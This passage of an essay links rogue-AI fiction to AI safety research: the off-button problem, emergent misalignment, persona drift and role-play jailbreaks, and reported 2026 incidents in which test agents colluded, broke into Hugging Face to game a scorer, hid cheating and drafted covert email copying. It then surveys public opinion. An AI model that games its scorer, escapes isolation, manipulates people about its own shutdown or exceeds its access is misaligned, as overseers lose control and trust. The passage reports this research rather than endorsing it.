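If capable agents protect their goals by default, their designers must make them willing to be corrected. Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to alter it or turn it off. It must not deceive or manipulate them, and it should repair a broken safety device or at least report it. Any new system it builds must also be corrigible.

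Soares and colleagues consider restraints a poor way to make an AI accept correction. If a toaster burns the bread, they write, nobody should fix it by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. Penalties for deception have the same weakness, because the machine will look for ways to mislead people that the definition of deception doesn't cover. Susan Calvin worried about something similar when she saw that a robot with only half of the First Law could kill someone in two steps, each of them permitted. Soares and colleagues would prefer a system that understands it may be flawed, whereas Nomad starts out convinced that it is perfect.

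They study the problem using an off button. The machine acts, its programmers either press the button or don't, and the machine acts again. It gets one score for doing its work and another for shutting down after a press. The score for shutting down is hard to choose.

A machine might earn 10 points for its work and face a 50 per cent chance of a button press. It can hide a fault from its programmers, which cuts that chance to 10 per cent, or alarm them, which raises it to 90 per cent. Either action takes effort, which lowers the score for its work to 9. The table gives the machine's expected score.

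| Points for shutting down | Leaves the button alone | Hides the fault | Alarms the programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

When shutting down is worth 2 points, the machine does best by hiding the fault. When it is worth 20, the machine does best by frightening its programmers into pressing the shutdown button, and Soares and colleagues warn that it might deliberately cause harm to achieve this. The machine leaves the button alone only when both outcomes are worth the same. Soares and colleagues prove general versions of the first two results and show that balancing the scores works in their simple model.

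But a machine that is indifferent to whether anyone presses its shutdown button has no incentive to repair the button when it breaks, or to put one in the machines it builds. Soares and colleagues set five requirements: the machine must shut down when told, must not prevent the order, must not provoke it, must pass this behaviour on to its successors, and must otherwise do its job. They found no design that met all five. Nayebi (2026) still used the same list to define the problem at a workshop in January 2026.

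Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. Such a machine would have no use for unlimited resources or a long life. If it became able to escape its controls, it would switch itself off, which would warn its makers. The obvious danger, shown in the bottom row of the table, is that the machine would manipulate people into shutting it down, but Goldstein and Robinson argue that designers can overcome this. Nomad adopts the goal of shutting down only in the last minute of its existence, after killing four billion people, so a designer would want that goal in place much earlier.

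### Goals that nobody wrote down

Omohundro and Soares treat a goal as a rule that gives every outcome a score. This is more precise than "sterilise whatever is in error", but an engineer could still, in principle, write it down. Omohundro accepted that the first builders of such systems might leave the goals implicit in an algorithm. Language models are closer to that case, if they have goals at all. Post-training adjusts numbers in the model, and none of them is a written instruction to be helpful. A model can recite its developers' instructions, but this is also text it has learned to produce, and it does not prove that the instructions govern what the model does.

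In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues showed that a model's behaviour can change greatly without anybody stating a new goal. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The examples did not mention power, violence or AI. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. It therefore depended on training the model to give flawed code to people who had not asked for it.

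Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each field they generated 6,000 questions with three sets of answers, one correct, one obviously wrong and one subtly wrong. They then asked each trained model 44 unrelated questions and counted the answers that showed intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts.

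Only the wrong answers produced misalignment, and they did so in every field. Subtle mistakes caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model that had learned to give bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. It was enough for a quarter of the health examples to be bad to cause mild misalignment, though with code it took three quarters.

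Unlike the computer in Lem's "Ananke", which acquired only one bad habit from its trainer, Cornelius, GPT-4o acquired a bad character along with the bad habit it learned. To find out why, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features that each respond to a certain kind of text. They searched 2.1 million features for those that had become more active after the bad training, and found ten that strongly controlled the misalignment. The strongest responds to the speech of morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". When they increased it in ordinary GPT-4o, the model became misaligned, and when they reduced it in the misaligned models, malicious answers became rarer.

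One suggested explanation for why training on bad advice also changes a model's other behavior is that the model learned many characters in pretraining, some of them villains. A villain would give careless or harmful advice, so strengthening the villain is an easy way for the training procedure to fit the examples, and the villain's other habits are strengthened too. The written reasoning of some models even included a name for the character, in one case a "bad boy persona".

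These are answers to questions, and a model that recommends robbing a bank has not formed a plan to rob one. The experiments therefore do not refute Omohundro, whose argument concerns systems that pursue goals over time. They do count against looking for a bad instruction to explain why a machine has turned bad. Wang and colleagues could read every example they used, and none told the model to be malicious in general.

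### The villain was there before the assistant

In fiction, whoever repairs an AI can usually restore its original character. A language model's original state would presumably be the model before post-training, which has no particular character and will continue a villain's speech as readily as a recipe.

Several studies from 2026 suggest that misalignment draws on features already in the model. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four models whose weights are public. Strengthening single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and adjusting the features in misaligned models brought the rate back almost to normal. The team traced the features to web documents, many of which tell of villains and domination. In a related test, reported in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits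 a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), researchers completely blocked the relevant part of the model's activity during the harmful training, and the misalignment did not return even after a second pass through the examples. Other teams had only penalised that activity, and the training had circumvented the penalty.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that some test questions drew much worse answers than others after the bad training. They could partly predict this pattern from the model's internal activity before that training, when the model still behaved well.

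Developers therefore add the sound state later, as the rebels in *Terminator 2* added the android's loyalty. Returning a language model to its earliest state would remove the assistant along with the fault. But engineers can still restore a model by loading a saved copy of a version that worked. OpenAI could have replaced the misaligned GPT-4o with the old one this way. Nobody in *Halo 4* does this for Cortana.

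### Drifting out of character

A model can also leave its usual character during a conversation, with no extra training. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this in three models, from Google, Alibaba and Meta. They had each model play up to 275 roles and recorded its average internal activity in each. They then used the difference between the average across these roles and the model's activity when answering as itself to define a scale, which they call the Assistant Axis. Roles such as evaluator and consultant are near the assistant's end of the scale, while bard, ghost and sea monster are far from it.

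When Lu and colleagues pushed the models away from the assistant persona, the models invented names and life stories. When they pushed further, the answers often turned mystical. Alibaba's Qwen, in the role of a software debugger, called itself C-17 and said, "I pray to the god of the code". The prayer resembles the religion that QT-1 preaches to other robots.

They then had other AI systems play the users in long conversations. The models stayed in character while they helped with programming and writing, but drifted when the user was in emotional distress or wanted to discuss what the AI really was. This drift sometimes led to harm. One user's family was worried about them, and Qwen assured the user that they were "touching the edges of something real", not losing touch with reality. People can also cause the drift on purpose. Prompts that told the models to play someone willing to help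 with harmful requests succeeded 65 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with less than 5 per cent for the same questions without a role.

The user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the scale. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the assistant's position on the scale steady, while demands that it reflect on its own nature or describe its experience moved it away from that position.

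Most of the heroes who talk machines down do it with philosophical appeals. Doolittle asks the bomb how it knows that anything exists, Kirk asks M-5 why it must survive, and Hogarth tells the Giant that he can choose who he is. With a language model, appeals like these would be more likely to cause the trouble than to end it. A practical request, such as asking for a checklist, might work better.

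In one test, Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play a broker of illegal financial information, and it answered one unethical question after another. The user then asked for practical explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research. After enough of these, Qwen's replies returned to the assistant's normal range. When the user next asked for help getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs. The practical questions had brought the assistant back by returning it to a familiar job, without any argument, whereas Kirk needs a valid argument because Nomad checks each step.

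Lu and colleagues also tried a mechanical remedy called activation capping. They measure how strongly a model's activity points towards the assistant, and whenever the reading falls below a chosen floor, they add just enough activity in that direction to bring it back to the floor. With a floor of 5, they would raise a reading of 3 by 2 and leave a reading of 7 unchanged. This cut harmful answers to the role-playing prompts by nearly 60 per cent without making the models worse at tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence. The cap is a little like Data's ethical program, which works only while it is running.

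The three models were much less capable than the best available, and the users were simulated, so people talking to commercial products may see more drift or less. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties a model only loosely to its assistant character. But starting a new conversation clears the drift, as it cleared the Bing chatbot's confusion.

### Whether retraining restores anything

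Emergent misalignment changes the numbers inside the model, so starting a new conversation does not remove it. Wang and colleagues took the version of GPT-4o trained on 6,000 pieces of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps, which they count as 120 examples, only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned, a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, worked almost as well and left 0.5 per cent of answers misaligned.

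On a wider set of tests, however, some kinds of bad behaviour were still more common than normal after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues think training on the original subject may undo the damage, while training on another subject mainly stops it from spreading.

Retraining GPT-4o on a second set of examples to remove its malice was a restoration by repair, in the sense of these stories. It changed what the model was disposed to do without giving it a reason, much as the virus in *Mass Effect 2* changes the heretics. But the heretics had reached their views by considering an offer, whereas an earlier set of examples had made GPT-4o malicious. By Young's standard, this difference makes the retraining a patch rather than a conquest.

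In *WALL-E*, the touch of a hand revives a self that the repair had only hidden, which is a closer parallel to real AI than it looks. If the assistant character was still in the model and needed only a push to become the most likely one again, that would explain how 120 examples can outweigh 6,000. Unfortunately, the villain character also remains in the model after it recovers and could return with another push, whereas viewers don't expect WALL-E to become somebody else the next time a stranger holds his hand.

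Wang and colleagues say their result does not show that light retraining can cure every kind of misalignment. It also does not test the theory that agents guard their goals, because the misaligned GPT-4o only answered questions and had no means of interfering with its own retraining. Agents differ because their developers give them tools and leave them to work through long tasks.

### OpenAI's agents in 2026

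In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two researchers from METR, an AI evaluation organisation, and one from Redwood Research, a safety group, spent six days at OpenAI to find out why. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

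Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they began looking for ways to get a passing score anyway. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the main motive for the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, adds that the agents tried to hide their cheating from the scorer but "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". The agents look much more like the robot that threw its pancake as high as it could than like the hateful AM of Ellison's story, although in this case hundreds of agents shared the work.

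The agents also thought the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but as far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never set up that check. Somebody could have corrected this belief, which is the kind of persuasion the theory allows. But the agents already had answers that would have passed, so learning the truth would probably have stopped the attack and let the cheating succeed.

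The agents also did not need anyone to remind them of their instructions. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks and took part anyway. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a reader points to one agent that judged the plan malicious and declined to join, and asks for its name so that people can honour it.

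It is not clear that these agents ever broke down. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, so there may have been no point at which reliable agents went wrong. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future inquiries to determine whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour. The July inquiry was narrower, concentrating on a single week. Its authors had to give much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report.

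Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* describes a later incident, disclosed on 18 November, in which an OpenAI agent wrote programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but is not certain, that the behaviour came from training meant to help its models resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read. If so, training in caution caused the fault, as it did in "Ananke".

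No published account of the response describes anyone persuading the agents to stop. The July attack faded after many of the agents' runs ended, for reasons the investigators could not determine. In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models, its second halt in three months according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). Inc. Russia (2026) mentions later reports that a model called GPT-6.2 Astra was delayed, but OpenAI has not confirmed any link to the incidents.

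The September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI linked the pause to a research model that had gained limited internet access through a configuration error. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company contained the incident, cut off internet access and had teams of agents look for ways out. It fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. These measures limit what an agent can reach without changing what it is trying to do, and Soares and colleagues had warned against relying on a machine that would resist its makers if it could.

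People outside OpenAI have focused on the humans in charge. California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that it had tested dangerous models without proper safeguards. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes that no court has tested the claims, and quotes OpenAI's reply that every major AI laboratory faces the same problem. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI is giving several outside research groups access to its experimental models and training data, though it can still withhold some material.

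In fiction, a hero who talks a machine down knows which machine has gone wrong and reaches it while it can still be persuaded. By contrast, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of the incidents it disclosed in October "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

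## What audiences and policymakers take from the stories

Most people have heard of *The Terminator*, but it is harder to establish whether the film has changed what they believe. Researchers have surveyed and interviewed viewers and, less often, run experiments on them. Most of this research is about whether stories make people afraid of AI. Much less of it is about whether people expect that someone could restore a rogue machine.

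### Killer robots and their fans

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, call these weapons "killer robots". Opponents accuse the campaigners of scaring the public with film monsters. Both sides assume that the films matter. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested that assumption in a 2018 study, which they summarise on the website Good Authority.

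Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of autonomous weapons and which popular films and series they had seen, several of them about killer robots. Half the sample answered the film questions first, so that the films would be fresh in their minds. The survey also tested whether the phrase "killer robots" made people more hostile to the weapons. Neither the phrase nor the question order had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. With two groups of 500, however, chance alone can produce a gap of about six percentage points, so a small effect could have gone undetected.

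In Young and Carpenter's survey of Americans, people who had seen a great deal of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Answering questions about films first strengthened that opposition, but only among the most devoted fans. When respondents explained their fears in their own words, most gave moral, philosophical or tactical reasons, and few mentioned science fiction. Young and Carpenter conclude that Americans dislike these weapons mainly because of the weapons themselves.

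Nobody assigned people to become fans, so something else about them may explain their opposition. But Young and Carpenter decided who saw the film questions first, so the extra opposition among the fans they reminded is better evidence that films can affect an opinion, at least for the length of a survey. This result still comes from one small group, and a survey that compares several groups will sometimes find a difference in one of them by chance.

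### Two American surveys from before ChatGPT

Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 for *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, and surveyed 1,205 of them again about six months later. Each time they asked how much people supported developing AI, publicly funding AI research and banning AI, and combined the answers into a score from 0 (strongly opposed to AI) to 4 (strongly in favour). The amount of science fiction people watched did not predict their score in March or how it changed by the autumn.

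Respondents to the first survey also reported what first came to mind when they thought of AI. About 11 per cent mentioned science fiction. Only 35 people, fewer than 2 per cent of the sample, named *The Terminator* or Skynet, its murderous computer network. Ten named HAL or *2001*, and five named *Star Trek*. One person mentioned both a fictional AI and the idea that AI would improve society.

Viewing did seem to matter in combination with other habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, Brewer and colleagues' statistical model predicted a later score of 2.89 for keen viewers of science fiction and 2.30 for people who didn't watch it. Discussing technology with friends, family or colleagues, by contrast, went with lower predicted scores among keen viewers: 1.77 for those who did so regularly and 2.65 for those who never did.

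Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news, which presented AI as progress more often than as a danger, helped fans see the dark films as exaggerated, while fans' friends may have preferred to talk about the frightening ones. This is plausible, but the survey did not record what people said in those conversations. The combinations also explained less than one percentage point of the variation in people's later scores, and Brewer and colleagues warn against overstating their importance.

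Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, held focus groups and ran an online survey with 1,222 responses. They found that Americans' knowledge of AI was patchy, and that people's beliefs about AI on screen were related to their beliefs about AI in reality. The relationship could run either way. A film may convince people that a robot apocalypse is likely, but people who already expect one will find the film more realistic.

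Baker, Scott and Toprac (2021) deposited a project data file dated April 2020. Both surveys therefore describe the public before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

### Why watching and worrying can go together

Science fiction fans can be more worried about autonomous weapons than other people even if watching films changes nobody's mind. Suppose that 60 per cent of people who read a lot about warfare oppose these weapons, compared with 30 per cent of everyone else. Suppose also that people who read about warfare enjoy science fiction, so they make up 80 per cent of heavy viewers but only 20 per cent of light viewers.

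Among the heavy viewers, 54 per cent oppose the weapons (48 of the 80 readers and 6 of the other 20). Among the light viewers, 36 per cent do (12 of the 20 readers and 24 of the other 80). A researcher who asked only about films and weapons would find an 18-point gap and might attribute it to the films.

Researchers can correct only for differences that they have measured. Brewer and colleagues did this for age, education, income, politics, religion and several other characteristics. Surveying the same people twice can also show whether viewing predicts a later change of opinion, but it cannot rule out that something else, such as a new job, changed the opinions of fans in particular. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, which compared American opinion in 2024 and 2025, found that views of AI science had not improved as more people used AI. It leaves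 for future work whether media exposure causes such views.

The lack of a correlation does not show that stories have no influence. Hopeful and frightening films may push people in opposite directions, so that their effects cancel out. A story may also have reached nearly everyone, even people who haven't seen it, in which case comparing viewers with non-viewers will not reveal its effect. One student in Budapest told an interviewer, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

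### Sixty students imagine the future

*Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) is based on interviews with 60 undergraduates aged 19 to 23, none of them studying science or technology. Half were interviewed in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. The students described the worst and the best future with AI that they could imagine, however unlikely, and separately said what they expected to happen.

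When describing a bad future, many students named *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or the television series *Black Mirror*. About a third gave a title instead of a description, and one answered, "Like the Matrix!" Students found good futures harder to describe. They hoped for better healthcare, cleaner homes and less tedious work, but most were brief and general, with only a few references to films. In their worst futures whole societies collapsed, while their best ones often resembled the present with more convenient appliances. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap".

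Few of the students treated the films as forecasts. Six said science fiction was entirely unrealistic, and two said it was highly realistic. The rest mostly thought it exaggerated real problems, and they tended to place its disasters 100 or 200 years away. A few came to view AI more favourably because the films seemed so unfairly negative.

Students were not always good judges of their own influences. Eight said that science fiction had not affected them, but seven of them had brought it up unprompted during the interview. Mentioning a film does not prove that it shaped a belief, since people also use familiar examples to explain what they already think. This is one reason to be cautious about how much of the gap to attribute to films. Several students pointed out that disaster is easier to turn into a plot than contentment is, and people might find it easier to imagine even if they had never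 seen a film. Vicsek and Pinter had no comparison group of people unfamiliar with these stories, and such people would have been hard to find in Budapest.

The later group relied less on films. Many had used ChatGPT or similar tools, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. The two groups had different members, so the study cannot show that any individual's views changed. Vicsek and Pinter acknowledge that the sample is also too small and particular to represent Hungarians in general.

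One student used *WALL-E* to describe a bad future in which people sit at home all day with nothing useful to do. The student did not mention the robot hero losing and regaining his memory. The audience of a story about a restored machine can draw a lesson unrelated to the restoration, so researchers cannot infer people's beliefs only from the plots they have seen.

### What people in four countries say about themselves

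For *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (2024), Bode, Huelss and colleagues surveyed slightly more than 500 people in each of France, India, Japan and the United States over the winter of 2022–23. They asked whether popular culture had influenced people's thinking on the regulation of AI weapons. In India 57 per cent said yes, as did 51 per cent in the United States and 39 per cent in France. In Japan, 51 per cent were unsure.

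When asked to explain how, 42 per cent of the Americans, 50 per cent of the Indians, 58 per cent of the French and 76 per cent of the Japanese said they didn't know. Most of those who gave a substantive answer favoured regulation without mentioning any story. Bode and colleagues say they cannot judge how far popular culture affects views on regulation, and their study was not designed to show causes.

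The written answers are more revealing than the percentages. Many people worried that malicious humans would use AI, which could happen without the machine rebelling or malfunctioning. Indian respondents cited Indian films such as *Robot*, and a French viewer said that the Swedish series *Real Humans* had made the need for laws clear. Another French respondent wrote that Asimov's Three Laws govern the world of robots, and found it distressing that "the military lobby is prepared to violate these laws". If the remark was serious, this person had mistaken a plot device for an existing safeguard. Such a false belief could matter more than general fear, because it suggests that the problem has already been solved.

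In their survey, Bode and colleagues asked about four kinds of story: AI as a source of military power, AI that overthrows its makers, AI that raises doubts about what it means to be human, and AI as a companion. None of the four is about a machine that breaks down and recovers. Respondents could mention such a machine in their own words, but the researchers did not ask whether they believed in one.

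### What experiments have shown

An experiment can avoid the problem of fans choosing their own films by randomly assigning what people see. In a 2021 study that Brewer and colleagues describe, James Bingaman and others showed people either menacing images of AI, including Skynet and the Marvel villain Ultron, or pictures of harmless helper robots, along with text that presented AI as either social progress or a Pandora's box. Support for AI was highest among people who saw friendly robots with the hopeful text, and lowest among those who saw menacing images with the text about danger. Pictures from films can evidently reinforce a message, but the study didn't test how people respond to a story in which an AI recovers.

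Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested non-fiction in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They gave people in the United States several pages of articles to read. Four groups read about either language models or recommendation systems, which suggest things to buy or watch. Some versions described the systems in human terms, such as thinking and making decisions, and others avoided such language. A fifth group read about catastrophic risks from AI. Participants answered questions before and after reading, and the researchers analysed the 815 responses from people who passed a comprehension test.

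Describing the systems in human terms made little or no difference. The text about catastrophe shifted opinions, although only 97 of the 815 participants had read it. A single reading session can therefore change what people say about AI, at least immediately afterwards. Fiction might not have the same effect, because readers may give more weight to an article that claims to be true. The result also does not show how years of hearing about thinking machines might affect opinions.

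### The experiment nobody seems to have run

These studies measure fear, support, familiarity with stories and views on regulation, but none separately measures the belief that a person can repair a rogue AI or persuade it to change course. Someone might strongly fear AI yet believe that a sufficiently clever argument would stop it, or like AI yet think that a faulty system should be scrapped.

Researchers could test this belief by writing one story about a ship's computer that breaks down and endangers its crew, then giving it different endings. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) shows how to keep everything else the same. In one of its experiments, all participants read the same account of a working day in the life of an AI called Corion, after reading different information about whether it could sense and feel.

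| Version | Ending | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | The captain argues the computer back to its senses | Tests belief in talking a machine round |
| Repair | An engineer finds the fault and corrects it | Tests belief in technical restoration |
| Shutdown | The crew disconnect the computer for good and get home safely | Provides a happy ending without a restoration |
| Unrelated | A crew with no computer survive a storm | Shows what people believe without the story |

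The shutdown version serves as a comparison because any happy ending might make readers optimistic. If the persuasion story raised confidence in argument more than the shutdown story did, mood would be a less likely explanation. *The As-If Machine* (2026) uses a similar precaution in an experiment on support for science funding. One group spent about six minutes writing with an AI system about a personal medical appointment delayed by budget cuts. A placebo group used the same system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity, so that writing with an AI could not by itself explain a difference between the groups.

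A week later, in what appeared to be a separate survey, participants would read a factual account of an AI agent that had started copying a company's private files. They would estimate the chance that explaining the mistake to the agent would stop it, and the chance that retraining would fix it. They would also say how long they would wait before cutting it off, to test whether a belief in persuasion might lead to a dangerous delay.

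The experiment would need about 355 people in each group, or some 1,400 altogether, if 30 per cent of those who read the shutdown story would try talking to the agent first and the persuasion story raised this to 40 per cent. That would give it an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If the persuasion story raised the figure only to 35 per cent, each group would need nearly 1,400 people for the same chance.

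Even a large study might miss the effect of a lifetime of films, since every participant would already have seen some. Researchers could partly address this by using several stories and repeating them over months. People's answers also might not match what they would do in an emergency. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, suspect that such doubts about validity have discouraged scientists from simulating future technologies at all. They recommend more immersive methods. In a study of these stories, participants could operate a simulated control room in which an AI agent starts to misbehave, and they could argue with it by keyboard or switch it off.

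### Reagan watches "WarGames"

*Dark Territory* (2016), the journalist Fred Kaplan's history of cyber warfare, traces one unusually clear path from a film to a government decision. President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. At a White House meeting a few days later, he described the plot to his advisers and some members of Congress. He then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether somebody could really break into the military's most sensitive computers.

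Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think". Officials began a review, and in September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, on the security of telecommunications and computer systems. The directive gave the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, a leading role in protecting government computers. Many in Congress disliked giving an intelligence agency influence over civilian systems, and the Computer Security Act of 1987 moved much of that work to a civilian body.

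Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the military, wrote about the dangers of networked computers in 1967, years before *WarGames* was made. The film's screenwriters later asked him whether their plot was plausible. He told them that even a supposedly closed military computer might have an outside line so that officers could work from home. Through the film, Ware's concern reached President Reagan, who had apparently never heard it.

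*WarGames* probably brought the decision forward, but something else might have had the same effect before long. In the summer of 1983, the FBI caught a group of young hackers from Milwaukee who had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. The directive also took 15 months and the work of many officials who had their own reasons to want it. Kaplan's account is good evidence that the film prompted the president's question, but not that the government would otherwise have done nothing.

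Reagan asked about the teenager in *WarGames* who gets into the computer. The directive likewise deals with intruders and eavesdroppers, not with a machine that cannot distinguish a game from a war and corrects itself by playing noughts and crosses. The film's story of a machine losing and regaining its sanity seems to have had no influence on the policy.

In 2023, President Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, whose villain is a rogue AI, some months before he signed an executive order on AI. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the film had given Biden more to worry about. But Biden's staff had already been working on AI, and nobody has shown that the film changed the order.

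Officials who use a film to explain a policy are easier to find than officials who adopt a policy because of a film. Reynolds (2023) recalls how Reagan's missile defence programme came to be called *Star Wars*. Critics gave it that name after Reagan had announced the plan, so the name is not evidence that the film inspired him. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, used the phrase "Terminator conundrum" for the problem of knowing what an armed machine might do. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators".

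Reynolds thinks such talk can do harm. It may encourage an arms race, because no country wants to be the one without Terminator-like weapons. It also draws attention away from less dramatic software that sorts data and helps choose targets, which can affect who lives and dies without having a will of its own. The quotations show that the films have given officials a shared vocabulary, but not that anyone bought or rejected a weapon because of it.

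### The quarrel over "The Terminator"

Some of the people most worried about AI dislike the comparison with *The Terminator*. skluug, who defends the comparison, quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper saying in 2021 that science fiction had damaged work on the risks of AI. Listeners who picture armed robots that deeply hate humanity will find the idea of such risks ridiculous. In a 2018 conversation with the writer Sam Harris, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about advanced AI, complained about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article.

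Yudkowsky makes a more general objection in a 2007 essay, "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence". An author invents the events of a story, so they are not evidence of what would happen in reality. Yudkowsky thinks viewers treat a film's events as if they had happened on another planet rather like Earth, even though few believe the film shows the actual future. They then begin a discussion of AI by asking whether it will be like *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, although only a screenwriter's choice singled out those two possibilities.

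The Budapest students fit this description fairly well. They knew the films were fiction, but most still assumed the disasters were enlarged versions of something real. The same objection applies to comforting stories. Captain Kirk wins his arguments with computers because the writers decided he would, and a hundred such victories would be evidence only of what writers and audiences enjoy. *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* makes the related point that stories written to entertain can neglect the social conditions in which a real technology operates.

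skluug replies that the central idea of *The Terminator* is the same as the serious worry: people may build an AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. skluug concedes that the time travel is absurd. The film also makes the war between people and machines look like a fair fight, and a far more intelligent opponent might leave people no chance. But somebody who insists that the danger is nothing like *The Terminator*, and then describes machines exterminating humanity, will confuse the audience or seem evasive.

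skluug also argues that fiction can win support for dealing with a real danger. The philosopher Toby Ord has described how the 1998 films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* helped efforts to track asteroids, together with news of a comet striking Jupiter. This is encouraging, but astronomers could point to the impact on Jupiter as well as to the films, and they could calculate the path of each asteroid they found. Nobody can calculate the path of a future AI so reliably.

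Experts have their own reasons for avoiding the subject. In the interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, many assumed that the public associates AI with robot uprisings, and almost all thought that superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, belonged in fiction. Vicsek and Pinter warn that people may ignore a real risk because it sounds like science fiction. OpenAI's runaway agents of 2026 have made it harder to dismiss an idea for that reason, although they were not superintelligent.

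Both sides make testable claims about audiences. Young and Carpenter found that the phrase "killer robots" made little difference to most people, which suggests the comparison may help or hurt less than either side thinks. Hou and colleagues changed readers' minds with articles about danger, but did not test whether mentioning a film would have made the articles more or less convincing.

Yudkowsky's warning and the case of *WarGames* are compatible. Reagan asked someone who could find out whether the military's computers were vulnerable, rather than taking the film as proof that they were. A story can raise a possibility that people have not considered, but they then need evidence to judge how likely it is. The comparison with *The Terminator* becomes misleading when people don't look for that evidence, whether they predict an uprising or laugh at the idea.

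### Users who ask for a chatbot back

Some people have already demanded the restoration of a real AI. In February 2023, when Microsoft limited conversations with its erratic Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, some users were upset to lose its strange personality. Ars Technica, reporting the reaction, wrote in its headline that Microsoft had "lobotomized" the chatbot. Microsoft considered the limit a repair, but these users thought it had damaged the chatbot and wanted the earlier Sydney back.

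A larger protest followed in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Users complained that the new model was cold, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI made the old model available again to paying subscribers. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, despite further protests.

Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied a similar case at Replika, an AI companion app. In early 2023 its makers stopped the companions from having erotic conversations, and many users felt that a different being had taken their companion's place. The researchers found that users who felt this way tended to mourn the old companion and think less of the new one. The users had kept their accounts and chat histories, but like the relatives of people with dementia, they judged identity largely by character.

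Users may regard a trait as part of a chatbot's true character even though its developer considers it a fault. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable. When users later asked for the old model back, a milder form of that warmth was part of what they wanted. Films may have given these users the idea of a damaged mind that deserves rescue, but a simpler reason for their request is that they had talked to the model every day and liked it.

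## How the stories enter the training of AI models

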